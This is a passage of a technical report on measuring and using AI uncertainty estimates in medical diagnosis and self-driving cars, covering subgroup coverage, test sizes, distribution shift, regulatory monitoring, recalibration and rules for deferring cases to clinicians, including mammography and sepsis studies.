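Average coverage can hide poor coverage for an age group, just as it can hide a missed disease. If prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 828 of 900 adults and 72 of 100 children, coverage is 90% overall but 72% for children. Calibration errors can also cancel out. If a model gives everyone a 20% risk, and 30% of patients are ill at one hospital and 10% at another of the same size, it is perfectly calibrated on average but underestimates risk at the first hospital and overestimates it at the second.

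The FDA warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can mask worse ones in others. Testing too few people in a subgroup can also hide a problem by chance. If true coverage for children is 72%, a test with ten children has an 18% chance of showing coverage of 90% or more.

Testing many subgroups also creates false alarms. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The FDA recommends deciding in advance how to handle this. For a safety check, the best response to an alarm is usually to collect more cases from that subgroup, since ignoring the alarm could leave a real problem in place.

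### Errors among the cases the AI decides

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted cases changes as the system defers more of them. (In this name, "coverage" means the share of cases the AI decides and has nothing to do with prediction sets.) To draw it, developers rank the test cases by uncertainty and remove the most uncertain ones first. The table compares two invented uncertainty estimates for the same model, which gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong:

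| Cases the AI decides | Errors left with estimate P | Errors left with estimate Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 42 (4.7%) |
| 800 | 12 (1.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| 500 | 8 (1.6%) | 2 (0.4%) |

A hospital whose doctors can review 100 cases should choose P, while one whose doctors can review 500 should choose Q. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but this averages over deferral rates that a hospital may never use. A more accurate model also tends to have a smaller area, even if its uncertainty estimate is no better.

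The curve counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as equal errors unless the developer weights them differently. It also doesn't show which patients the system defers to doctors or how accurately the doctors diagnose them.

A product in use has a fixed confidence threshold, so a test that only ranks cases by confidence can miss a change in how many cases the product defers. If a new scanner makes the model less confident about every image, the ranking may stay the same, but a threshold that used to defer 20% of cases may defer 60%. The test report should therefore include the error and deferral rates at the threshold the product will use.

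### How many cases a test needs

If the true rate of unflagged errors is r, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5%, so a test without any unflagged errors needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), or roughly 3 / r

cases. For a limit of 0.1%, that means 2,995 consecutive cases without an unflagged error. For one in a million, it means about 3 million. Abbaspour and colleagues' example of a target for cars, one undesired event per million kilometres, would take about 3 million kilometres without an event.

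The estimate in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) follows from the same formula. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to drive further if there were even one death.

A test can allow for some errors if it is larger:

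| Unflagged errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | about 10,510 |

The smallest test, which uses 2,995 cases and allows no unflagged errors, is risky for the developer because a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The same system has a 57% chance of passing the test that uses 10,510 cases and allows up to five errors. Developers have to choose the number of allowed errors in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes passing too likely.

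Only cases to which the limit applies count. If the limit concerns cleared patients and the software clears half of all patients, the smallest test needs about 6,000 patients. Someone also has to establish the correct diagnosis for each cleared patient. (Bayesian methods can reduce these numbers by including earlier evidence.)

### Repeated scans and neighbouring frames

The formula requires independent cases. Ten scans of one patient show the same anatomy and often the same disease, so a model that misreads one will probably misread others. If each patient has m scans, and the correlation between errors on any two of them is ρ, then n scans provide about as much information as

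n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 scans of 300 patients and a correlation of 0.5, that is only about 545. A test without an unflagged error would then support a limit of about 0.55% instead of 0.1%.

The problem is worse with video. A 20-minute drive at ten frames a second produces 12,000 frames, but if the correlation between any two of them is just 0.05, they provide only about as much information as 20 independent frames. A longer drive would hardly raise that number. The figure is too low for a varied route, because frames become less correlated as the scene changes, but it shows why a company can't prove a limit of one in a million with a few days of video.

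The safest solution is to count whole patients, drives or approaches, as in the corrected version of Hawkins's stop-sign requirement, and to treat each as a failure if it contains any unflagged error. For other measures, such as ECE, developers can calculate the margin of error by resampling whole patients or drives instead of single images.

How strict an error limit is depends on what counts as one error. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' example requirements, software that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software produces at least five scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit would allow 1,800 wrong scores. If "one false classification" means one uninterrupted episode, the car could satisfy both limits while being wrong for six minutes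 in a row.

### When the hospital, the scanner or the weather changes

Developers add an uncertainty estimate to catch the model's errors, but the conditions that cause more errors can also make the estimate worse. In this invented example, a car approaches 1,000 stop signs in clear air and 1,000 in fog:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the estimate flags | 40 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
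| Unflagged errors | 10 | 80 |

The model makes four times as many errors in fog, but unflagged errors increase eightfold.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with blur, noise, fog and other damage at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and the uncertainty estimates got worse with every method. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on damaged ones. Deep ensembles held up best, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

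More recent models behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested large pre-trained models on everyday photographs and four sets of biomedical images, including skin images with added damage. The models were often underconfident on ordinary images and better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. The better calibration may be partly a coincidence. For example, a model might be 80% confident and 90% accurate on clean images. If poor light lowers its accuracy to 78% without changing its confidence, its calibration error shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. Correcting its confidence on clean images would raise it to 90% and leave the model 12 points overconfident in poor light. The study found that such corrections became less reliable as the images changed more, and sometimes made calibration worse.

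*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared calibration methods on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. Methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on ordinary data. Ensembles were again among the most effective.

The calibration method that works best on familiar data may not be the best one for a new hospital. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods by their expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data and again on data from elsewhere, using eight models that combine medical images with text. For most of the models tested on photographs of diabetic eye disease, the correlation between the two rankings was negative or close to zero. A correlation of zero means that about as many pairs of methods change order as keep it. A hospital should therefore compare the methods on data from its own patients.

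For driving, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge et al., 2023) tested models that label street scenes. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities, and the tests included Indian roads, fog, rain, snow and darkness. Newer models kept more of their accuracy than older ones in unfamiliar conditions, but their uncertainty estimates were not more reliable overall. A carmaker that switches to a more robust model therefore can't assume that the new model's confidence scores are more reliable too.

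Calibration can also fail while other results stay good. Over nine years, Davis and colleagues (2017) followed models that predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. The models ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the beginning, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, a change that would not be visible from the AUC alone.

These studies mostly measure calibration instead of unflagged errors at a fixed threshold, so developers still have to measure unflagged errors themselves. They should exclude all data from one hospital, scanner model or city during development, then compare errors, deferrals and unflagged errors on that data with the results on familiar data.

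### Monitoring after release

The FDA's draft guidance recommends that manufacturers watch for falling performance and its possible causes, such as changes in patients, prevalence, input data and user behaviour. It also recommends a plan for correcting problems and informing users. The FDA generally does not require companies to submit a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, which lets a device onto the market because it is similar to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for a high-risk device.

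Manufacturers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But if software clears a patient with 99% confidence and another clinic finds the missed melanoma a year later, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

The draft's section on monitoring does not mention calibration or deferral. A manufacturer that relies on an uncertainty estimate should track both for each hospital separately. It should also investigate any fall in deferrals, since a scanner update could make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

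The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency issued the request on 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA asked companies and hospitals which measures they use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance falls. None of the questions mentions confidence or calibration, and the request proposes no policy.

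Methods for monitoring AI devices after release are still under development. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit that promotes safe healthcare, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to agree on how they would notice a failing device and who may switch it off.

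ISO/PAS 8800 has similar field-data measures for cars, but it connects monitoring more directly to the assurance argument, which the company re-evaluates periodically. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that, according to the specification, certain operating conditions might invalidate the argument. For example, a claim of 95% coverage based on summer driving may no longer hold in the first winter.

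### Recalibrating and moving a threshold

When monitoring shows that a model's probabilities have become wrong, the manufacturer can recalibrate it. If only the prevalence of a disease has changed, it is enough to multiply each patient's odds by the new odds of disease in the population and divide by the old ones. For example, if prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, a probability of 50% becomes about 7.5%. This correction fails if the disease also looks different in the new population, and the manufacturer then needs new cases with known diagnoses.

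Changing the threshold can clear the same patients as recalibrating the probabilities. If the software gives a 1% risk to people whose true risk is 2%, halving the threshold has the same effect as doubling the probabilities, and doing both would correct the error twice. Recalibration is usually better because clinicians may also see the probabilities.

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on such changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

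One example in the guidance, according to the consultancy StarFish Medical, is a patient monitor that the manufacturer may retrain to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin. A plan for the mole software might follow the same pattern:

| Part of the plan | Recalibration | Moving the threshold for clearing patients |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Refit the two numbers that stretch and shift the scores | Lower the threshold from 1.3% to as little as 0.8% |
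| Method | Fit on recent patients with known diagnoses and test on others | Test on recent patients whom nobody used to choose the threshold |
| Pass mark | The 95% upper confidence limit on melanomas among cleared patients is below 1.3% | The same, with no more than 40% of patients deferred |
| Impact | A hospital with few melanomas may get a poor fit | Dermatologists may have too many patients to see |

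The plan should not let the manufacturer raise the threshold above 1.3%, because that limit comes from costs the hospital has set.

The law firm Ballard Spahr says planned changes must be specific and verifiable, so a promise to "recalibrate when necessary" would be too vague. StarFish Medical expects a change to need a new submission if it isn't in the plan or the manufacturer can't follow the agreed method.

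ISO/PAS 8800 does not offer this advance permission. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. A new temperature or threshold changes the system's behaviour even if the network stays the same, so a carmaker following the specification should treat each such change as a modification and re-approve the system. A medical manufacturer with an authorised plan instead has to show that each change meets the plan's criteria.

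### When the truth arrives late or never

Adaptive conformal methods adjust prediction sets continuously. In the version that Gibbs and Candès proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the software updates its working error rate after every case:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the rate adjusts. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which tends to make the next set larger. A success instead raises it to 10.05%. Over 10,000 cases, the share of misses will be within about 1.8 percentage points of 10%, however much the data change.

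That guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses may still cluster in the first hour of snow, before the sets have grown enough. The method may also have to include every possible answer for a while, which gives the planner no information.

This also requires knowing whether each set contained the true answer. A car can often check this within seconds. It can usually compare its prediction of where a pedestrian will be in three seconds with where the pedestrian actually is, and it can check an estimated distance again from closer up. But if it fails to detect a pedestrian who walks away unharmed, it may never have a record of the miss.

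In medicine, it takes longer to find out whether the software was right. A biopsy result may take days or weeks, and patients whom the software clears usually have no biopsy. If the software were updated using only referred patients, the data would include none of the melanomas it missed, which are the errors that matter most. Suppose it clears 100 patients a week, and the share of them with melanoma rises from 0.5% to 2%. If the hospital relies on one year of follow-up to find missed cases, the software will have cleared about 104 people with melanoma before the first results arrive, instead of the 26 expected at the earlier rate.

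*Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) points out that conformal prediction needs calibration cases from the new population, which are often unavailable. If only the mix of patients has changed, the developer can instead give the old calibration cases new weights. For example, if children make up 10% of the old cases and 30% of the new hospital's patients, each child counts three times as much. This requires no new diagnoses, but it fails if the relationship between scans and diagnoses has also changed.

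The paper proposes another check that needs no calibration cases, for software that reconstructs CT images. The software reconstructs the image several times from different subsets of the measurements, and large differences between the results suggest that the patient is unlike the training data. The demonstration used a model trained only on zeros to reconstruct other handwritten digits. Even if the method works on patients, the reconstructions could all contain the same mistake.

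The most dependable solution is to check a random sample of cleared patients, however confident the software was. If dermatologists examine 20 of the 100 people cleared each week, they will see 200 in ten weeks. They would expect to find one melanoma at the old rate and four at the new rate. The chance of finding four or more at the old rate is only about 2%, so if they did, the hospital would have good reason to stop clearing patients automatically after ten weeks instead of waiting a year.

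## Deciding in diagnosis when to hand a case to a clinician

A hospital with a tested uncertainty estimate still needs a rule for who looks at which case. The designs in use differ mainly in what the AI may decide alone:

| Design | What the AI decides alone | What reaches a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Defer the least certain cases | Every case above a confidence threshold, whether healthy or ill | The doubtful cases |
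| Clear the most certain negatives | Only that a patient is healthy, and only when it is very sure | Everything else |
| Learn who does better | Cases with scores at which the AI has beaten clinicians in the past | Cases with scores at which clinicians have beaten the AI |
| Show the uncertainty | Nothing | Every case, with the estimate beside it |

The thresholds for handing a case to a clinician come from Chow's rule or from a limit on missed disease. Most of the evidence comes from screening, where the same question arises thousands of times a week and most patients are healthy.

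### Deferring the least certain cases

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. They tested it on 53,576 photographs and measured its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. When they set aside the most uncertain 20% of photographs, as if referring them to a doctor, accuracy on the rest rose from about 87% to 90%, whereas setting aside 20% at random left it at 87%.

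Deferring one photograph in five caught only about two in five of the network's errors. At 87% accuracy on all the photographs, the network makes about 7,000 errors, and at 90% accuracy on the 42,900 that remain after deferral, it still makes about 4,300.

A stronger network also gained less from deferral. For moderate or worse disease, deferring 20% of cases raised the AUC of the team's own network from 0.927 to 0.947, but raised the AUC of a network from a public competition only from 0.947 to 0.954.

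Leibig and colleagues found that dropout identified doubtful cases better than the network's ordinary softmax probabilities. Jebeli and colleagues later found that softmax did better than the disagreement within an ensemble, so a clinic can't assume that a more elaborate estimate is better. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) provides free tests on retinal photographs for comparing such methods.

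Conformal prediction offers a different rule for deferral, under which a clinician reviews every case whose prediction set contains more than one answer. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to an AI system for detecting cancer in prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies from the laboratory and scanners that had supplied the training data, the AI alone made 14 errors, 10 of them missed cancers. With prediction sets at 99.9% confidence, one error remained, also a missed cancer, and 175 biopsies (22%) went to a pathologist, about 13 for each error avoided.

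The system flags a larger share of cases when they are unusual. On 179 biopsies with rare tissue types, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 143 biopsies, or 80%. That is reasonable for a system with little information about such tissue, but it leaves most of the work to the pathologist.

Grading the cancers was even harder. The AI alone disagreed with an experienced pathologist on 33% of grades. Prediction sets at 80% confidence reduced this to 18%, but 43% of the cancers then had more than one possible grade.

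The guarantee failed, as theory predicts, when Olsson and colleagues tested it on biopsies from other scanners and laboratories. But a statistical comparison with the calibration cases detected the change after 49 biopsies from a new scanner, and after 10 to 12 when the laboratory was also new. A hospital could run the same check in its first week of using the software.

### Learning when the clinician does better

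Handing an uncertain case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built CoDoC, a system that checks this. It needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, and it hands new cases to a clinician at scores where the clinicians were right more often.

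Suppose clinicians read 85 of 100 past mammograms with a score of 0.4 correctly, and the AI read 70 correctly. CoDoC would defer a new mammogram with that score to a clinician. If the AI was correct on 99 of 100 at a score of 0.05 and clinicians on 96, the AI would decide. The developer sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm. A hospital may have few cancers near any one score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when there were few past cases and made almost no difference when there were many.

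The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary:

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

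The tuberculosis results are more instructive because CoDoC sometimes failed. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial AI products that decide who needs a laboratory test. CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of the products. It did not improve the two best products, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. The team then trained CoDoC on the test cases, which is not a fair test of performance but shows how well any rule based on these confidence scores could do. Even then, it gained almost nothing. A hospital can run this check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

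All of these workflows were simulated from past readings, in which radiologists saw the usual mix of easy and difficult images and did not know which cases an AI would find hard. Radiologists who see only deferred cases may perform differently. One of the American tests also contained only about 30 cancers.

A radiologist who is unsure can also let the AI decide. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* retrospectively compares this approach with others. The highest AUC in the abstract was 88%, compared with 83% for radiologists alone, and it came from combining the radiologist's and the AI's opinions in the uncertain cases.

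### Clearing the most certain negatives

Fewer than 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, so software that recognises clearly normal mammograms could considerably reduce radiologists' reading. The strongest evidence is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as low or intermediate risk and two read the high-risk ones, so a radiologist still read every mammogram.

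*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI-supported reading in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, with 44% less reading. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Halving the reading of low-risk mammograms did not noticeably increase missed cancers in the trial. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

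A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose mammograms went through both this process and standard double reading, which made autonomous clearance safe to test. The AI process cut the workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and so failed the trial's criterion for recalls. Recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast.

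The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and left most of the others unmarked. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier test on nearly 1.2 million old mammograms, which suggested that this combination could improve accuracy.

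With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls did not increase. The comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for mammograms tagged "normal", so the two groups of women differed. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But recalls rose in the Spanish trial, which actually used such a process, so a programme shouldn't count on having fewer of them.

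Workload savings also depend heavily on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that the share of chest X-rays that AI systems handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, mostly because some studies sampled the general population and others sampled people at high risk. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the average AUC across studies is 0.89, but the AUC at a new site could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

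Some researchers first decide how much work to save, then set the cut-off to match. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a simulation whose cut-off was meant to clear about half of all examinations. The workload target then determines how many cancers are missed. Researchers should instead limit missed cancers first and let that limit determine how much work is saved.

### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

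*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that warns of sepsis in emergency departments and intensive care. The model first compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, for instance because many measurements are missing, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

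Across more than 6 million predictions, about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and about 8% of those for patients with sepsis were indeterminate. In intensive care at a second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. On a 20-bed ward, that is roughly one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of one every 10. The two models also differed in other ways, so the "indeterminate" answer may account for only part of the reduction. With either model, about three in four alarms were false.

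Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should handle an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating the causes of indeterminacy, so that missing data could prompt a blood test. A later system, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, partly does this for doubtful risk scores. A score in the range where alarms are least reliable triggers a language model, which assesses the patient for 19 conditions, including several that resemble sepsis.

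COMPOSER is also one of the few models of this kind with evidence on survival. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before its introduction at two emergency departments in San Diego with 1,152 afterwards. Alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month and said in over half of cases that they would notify a doctor immediately. After the introduction, in-hospital mortality was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted from earlier trends, a difference that corresponds to 22 lives in five months.

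More than half of that effect depends on the statistical model's prediction that deaths would rise. Mortality before COMPOSER's introduction was 10.3%, so a plain before-and-after comparison gives about 9 lives saved. If the predicted rise was wrong, the benefit is smaller. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no control group, and staff may have paid more attention to sepsis simply because a new system had arrived. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics. They compared COMPOSER with no COMPOSER, so nobody knows whether a version without the "indeterminate" answer would have saved as many people.

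### Whether showing uncertainty helps

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see an uncertainty estimate, so none can show that the estimate itself improved a diagnosis. Shashikumar and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment, in which telling users that a case was unusual helped them notice and correct a model's mistakes.

Results for AI advice in general are mixed. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopies that Sánchez reviews, software that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a randomised trial of written cases, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors made little use of the good information they had, and they could do the same with a well-calibrated probability.

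The format may matter as much as the number. Here is how software might present one mole to a dermatologist:

| Format | Display | Advantage | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Melanoma: 30% | The doctor can compare it with a threshold for biopsy | It looks equally exact whether 20 or 20,000 similar cases lie behind it |
| Interval | 30% (10% to 60%) | It shows how little the model had to go on | A worried reader may see only the 60% |
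| Prediction set | Benign mole or melanoma | It names what the doctor has to rule out | It can look the same at 16% and at 80% |
| Traffic light | Amber | It takes a second to read | It hides both the cut-off and the reason |

Van Daalen and colleagues favour a traffic light over a number. They fear that any number will turn into a "magic cutoff", as happened with a value of 2.5 on PET scans. Doctors use that value to separate benign from malignant tumours, although the measurement varies with the scanner and the patient. Van Daalen and colleagues want each clinic to tune the colours to its own model and diseases, but they have not tested the idea on clinicians. Whoever sets the colours still has to choose cut-offs, and the doctor can no longer see how close a case was to one.

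The German screening software is the nearest thing to a field test of such categories, since it marked mammograms as normal, suspicious or neither. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds on unmarked ones and 99 seconds on those with an alert, though some of the difference reflects how hard the images were. The tags also led some radiologists to read the "normal" mammograms with the AI software and then switch to another program for the rest, which nobody had planned. In the group without AI support, 3,140 mammograms were suspicious enough for an alert, but no radiologist saw those alerts.

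A reader study like the one suggested earlier could also compare formats by giving each group of clinicians a different display. The cases should include some in which the AI is confidently wrong. The researchers would compare the groups' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, how often they follow it, and how long they take.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence or weighing it. In the experiments Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Training may not be enough to prevent this, because erroneous advice also misled doctors who had taken a course on AI. Doctors may also lose skill as they get used to AI. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they got used to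 working with it and 22.4% afterwards. These studies are small or not randomised, so they are better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is.

An uncertainty estimate can reduce automation bias in the cases it flags and increase it in the others. Suppose clinicians notice half of an AI's errors when it shows no estimate, but with an estimate they notice 80% of the flagged errors and 30% of the rest. Out of 10 errors, they would catch an average of 6.5 if the estimate flags 7 but only 4.5 if it flags 3, compared with 5 without an estimate. In this example, the estimate helps only if it flags more than 4 in 10 errors, which is about the share the retinopathy network flagged when it deferred a fifth of its photographs.

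The German data may show this effect. Among mammograms tagged "normal", radiologists in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, compared with 2.3 in the control group. The tag may have made the AI group's radiologists less attentive, but they recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest skimming. The two groups of women also differed from the start.

Keeping the AI's result from readers until they have reached their own conclusion offers some protection. The German safety net alerts radiologists only after they have reached a conclusion. In the British programme described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the two or three ordinary readers could not see the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, a panel of senior readers reviewed the case. Both arrangements help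 catch cancers that people miss and the AI finds, but not those that both miss.

### Where deferral breaks down

Staff may not have time to review every deferred case. If COMPOSER scored 20 intensive-care patients every hour and a quarter of the results were indeterminate, which is close to the rate for patients without sepsis, the ward would get 120 indeterminate results a day, too many to investigate individually. The number can also jump without warning. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British hospitals connected Google's mammography system to live data at 12 sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test set that the thresholds needed recalibrating. A hospital should decide beforehand what happens on a day with twice the usual deferrals. Letting the queue grow is safer than quietly raising the threshold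 to defer fewer cases, provided that urgent cases go first.

Deferred cases are often hard for people too. Olsson and colleagues compared their prediction sets with the opinions of 23 specialists who had each graded the same 87 biopsies. At 80% confidence, the sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual grades, so the AI was unsure between roughly the same grades that the specialists were split between. A single pathologist's review of such a biopsy adds one more opinion to that disagreement. If doctors are 95% accurate on ordinary cases but 80% accurate on deferred ones, a hospital that assumes the same accuracy for both will expect 5 errors per 100 deferred cases and get 20. For these cases, a second specialist or another test may be more useful than a single review.

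A system can also defer some groups of patients more often than others. CoDoC deferred women over 70 more often, although it had no information about age, because the AI's scores for them more often fell in the range where radiologists did better. This recovered much of the accuracy the AI lost in this group, but the radiologists alone would still have given fewer false alarms. Where a review takes days, the group with more deferrals also waits longer.

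Equal deferral rates are no proof of fairness, as an invented example shows. An AI examines 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin, and defers 200 of each:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 100 |
| Errors among the deferred cases | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that no one reviews | 10 | 60 |

The software needs to defer more patients with dark skin to clinicians, or its developer needs to improve it for them. Hospitals should compare groups by the errors that remain after the whole process, including the clinician's review, and by deferral rate and waiting time. The British study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but it tested the AI's readings, not a rule for deferring cases.

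### One day at a screening centre

The German figures can be used to work out how these choices affect reading time. Suppose a centre screens 200 women a day, and the software tags 113 of the mammograms as normal and leaves the other 87 without that tag. A reading takes an average of 39 seconds with the tag and 67 seconds without it.

| Plan | Readings | Radiologists' time | Cancers lost among mammograms with the tag |
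|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 400 | 5 h 41 min | None of those that radiologists can find |
| One reads the tagged mammograms, two read the rest | 287 | 4 h 28 min | Fewer than one in 51 working days |
| Nobody reads the tagged mammograms | 174 | 3 h 14 min | One in 51 working days |

Leaving the tagged mammograms unread removes 57% of the readings but only 43% of the reading time, because tagged mammograms are quicker to read. The figure of one cancer lost in 51 days is based on the 45 cancers that radiologists found among 262,055 tagged mammograms. Radiologists spend about 125 hours reading tagged mammograms for every cancer they find in them.

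The safety net is a far better use of radiologists' time. At the rates Eisemann and colleagues report, the centre would get about 1.7 alerts a day and find a cancer through them about every six days. Each cancer found would take 11 alerts, or less than 20 minutes of reading, plus further tests for the women recalled. The second radiologist who reads each mammogram might have found some of these cancers anyway. Even so, a centre that is short of radiologists should give up the second reading of tagged mammograms long before it gives up the alerts.

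If nobody reads the tagged mammograms, the centre also loses its main way of noticing that the software has got worse. Checking a random sample worked well in the mole example, where at least 1 in 200 cleared patients had melanoma, but only about 1 in 5,800 tagged mammograms has a missed cancer. If the centre checked a random tenth of its tagged mammograms, 11 a day, it would take about two years to find one. Screening programmes that clear women automatically therefore need to pool these checks across many centres and trace interval cancers, as MASAI did.

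## Using uncertainty in a self-driving car

An uncertainty estimate helps a self-driving car only if it reaches the part of the software that chooses the speed, and in most automated cars it has to pass through several modules first. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence: perception turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, planning predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path, and control carries it out. The modules exchange data through fixed interfaces, so if an interface has no field for uncertainty, the next module doesn't receive the estimate.

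| Stage | Form the uncertainty takes | How software often throws it away |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Probabilities for the label, an interval for the position | It passes on only the likeliest label |
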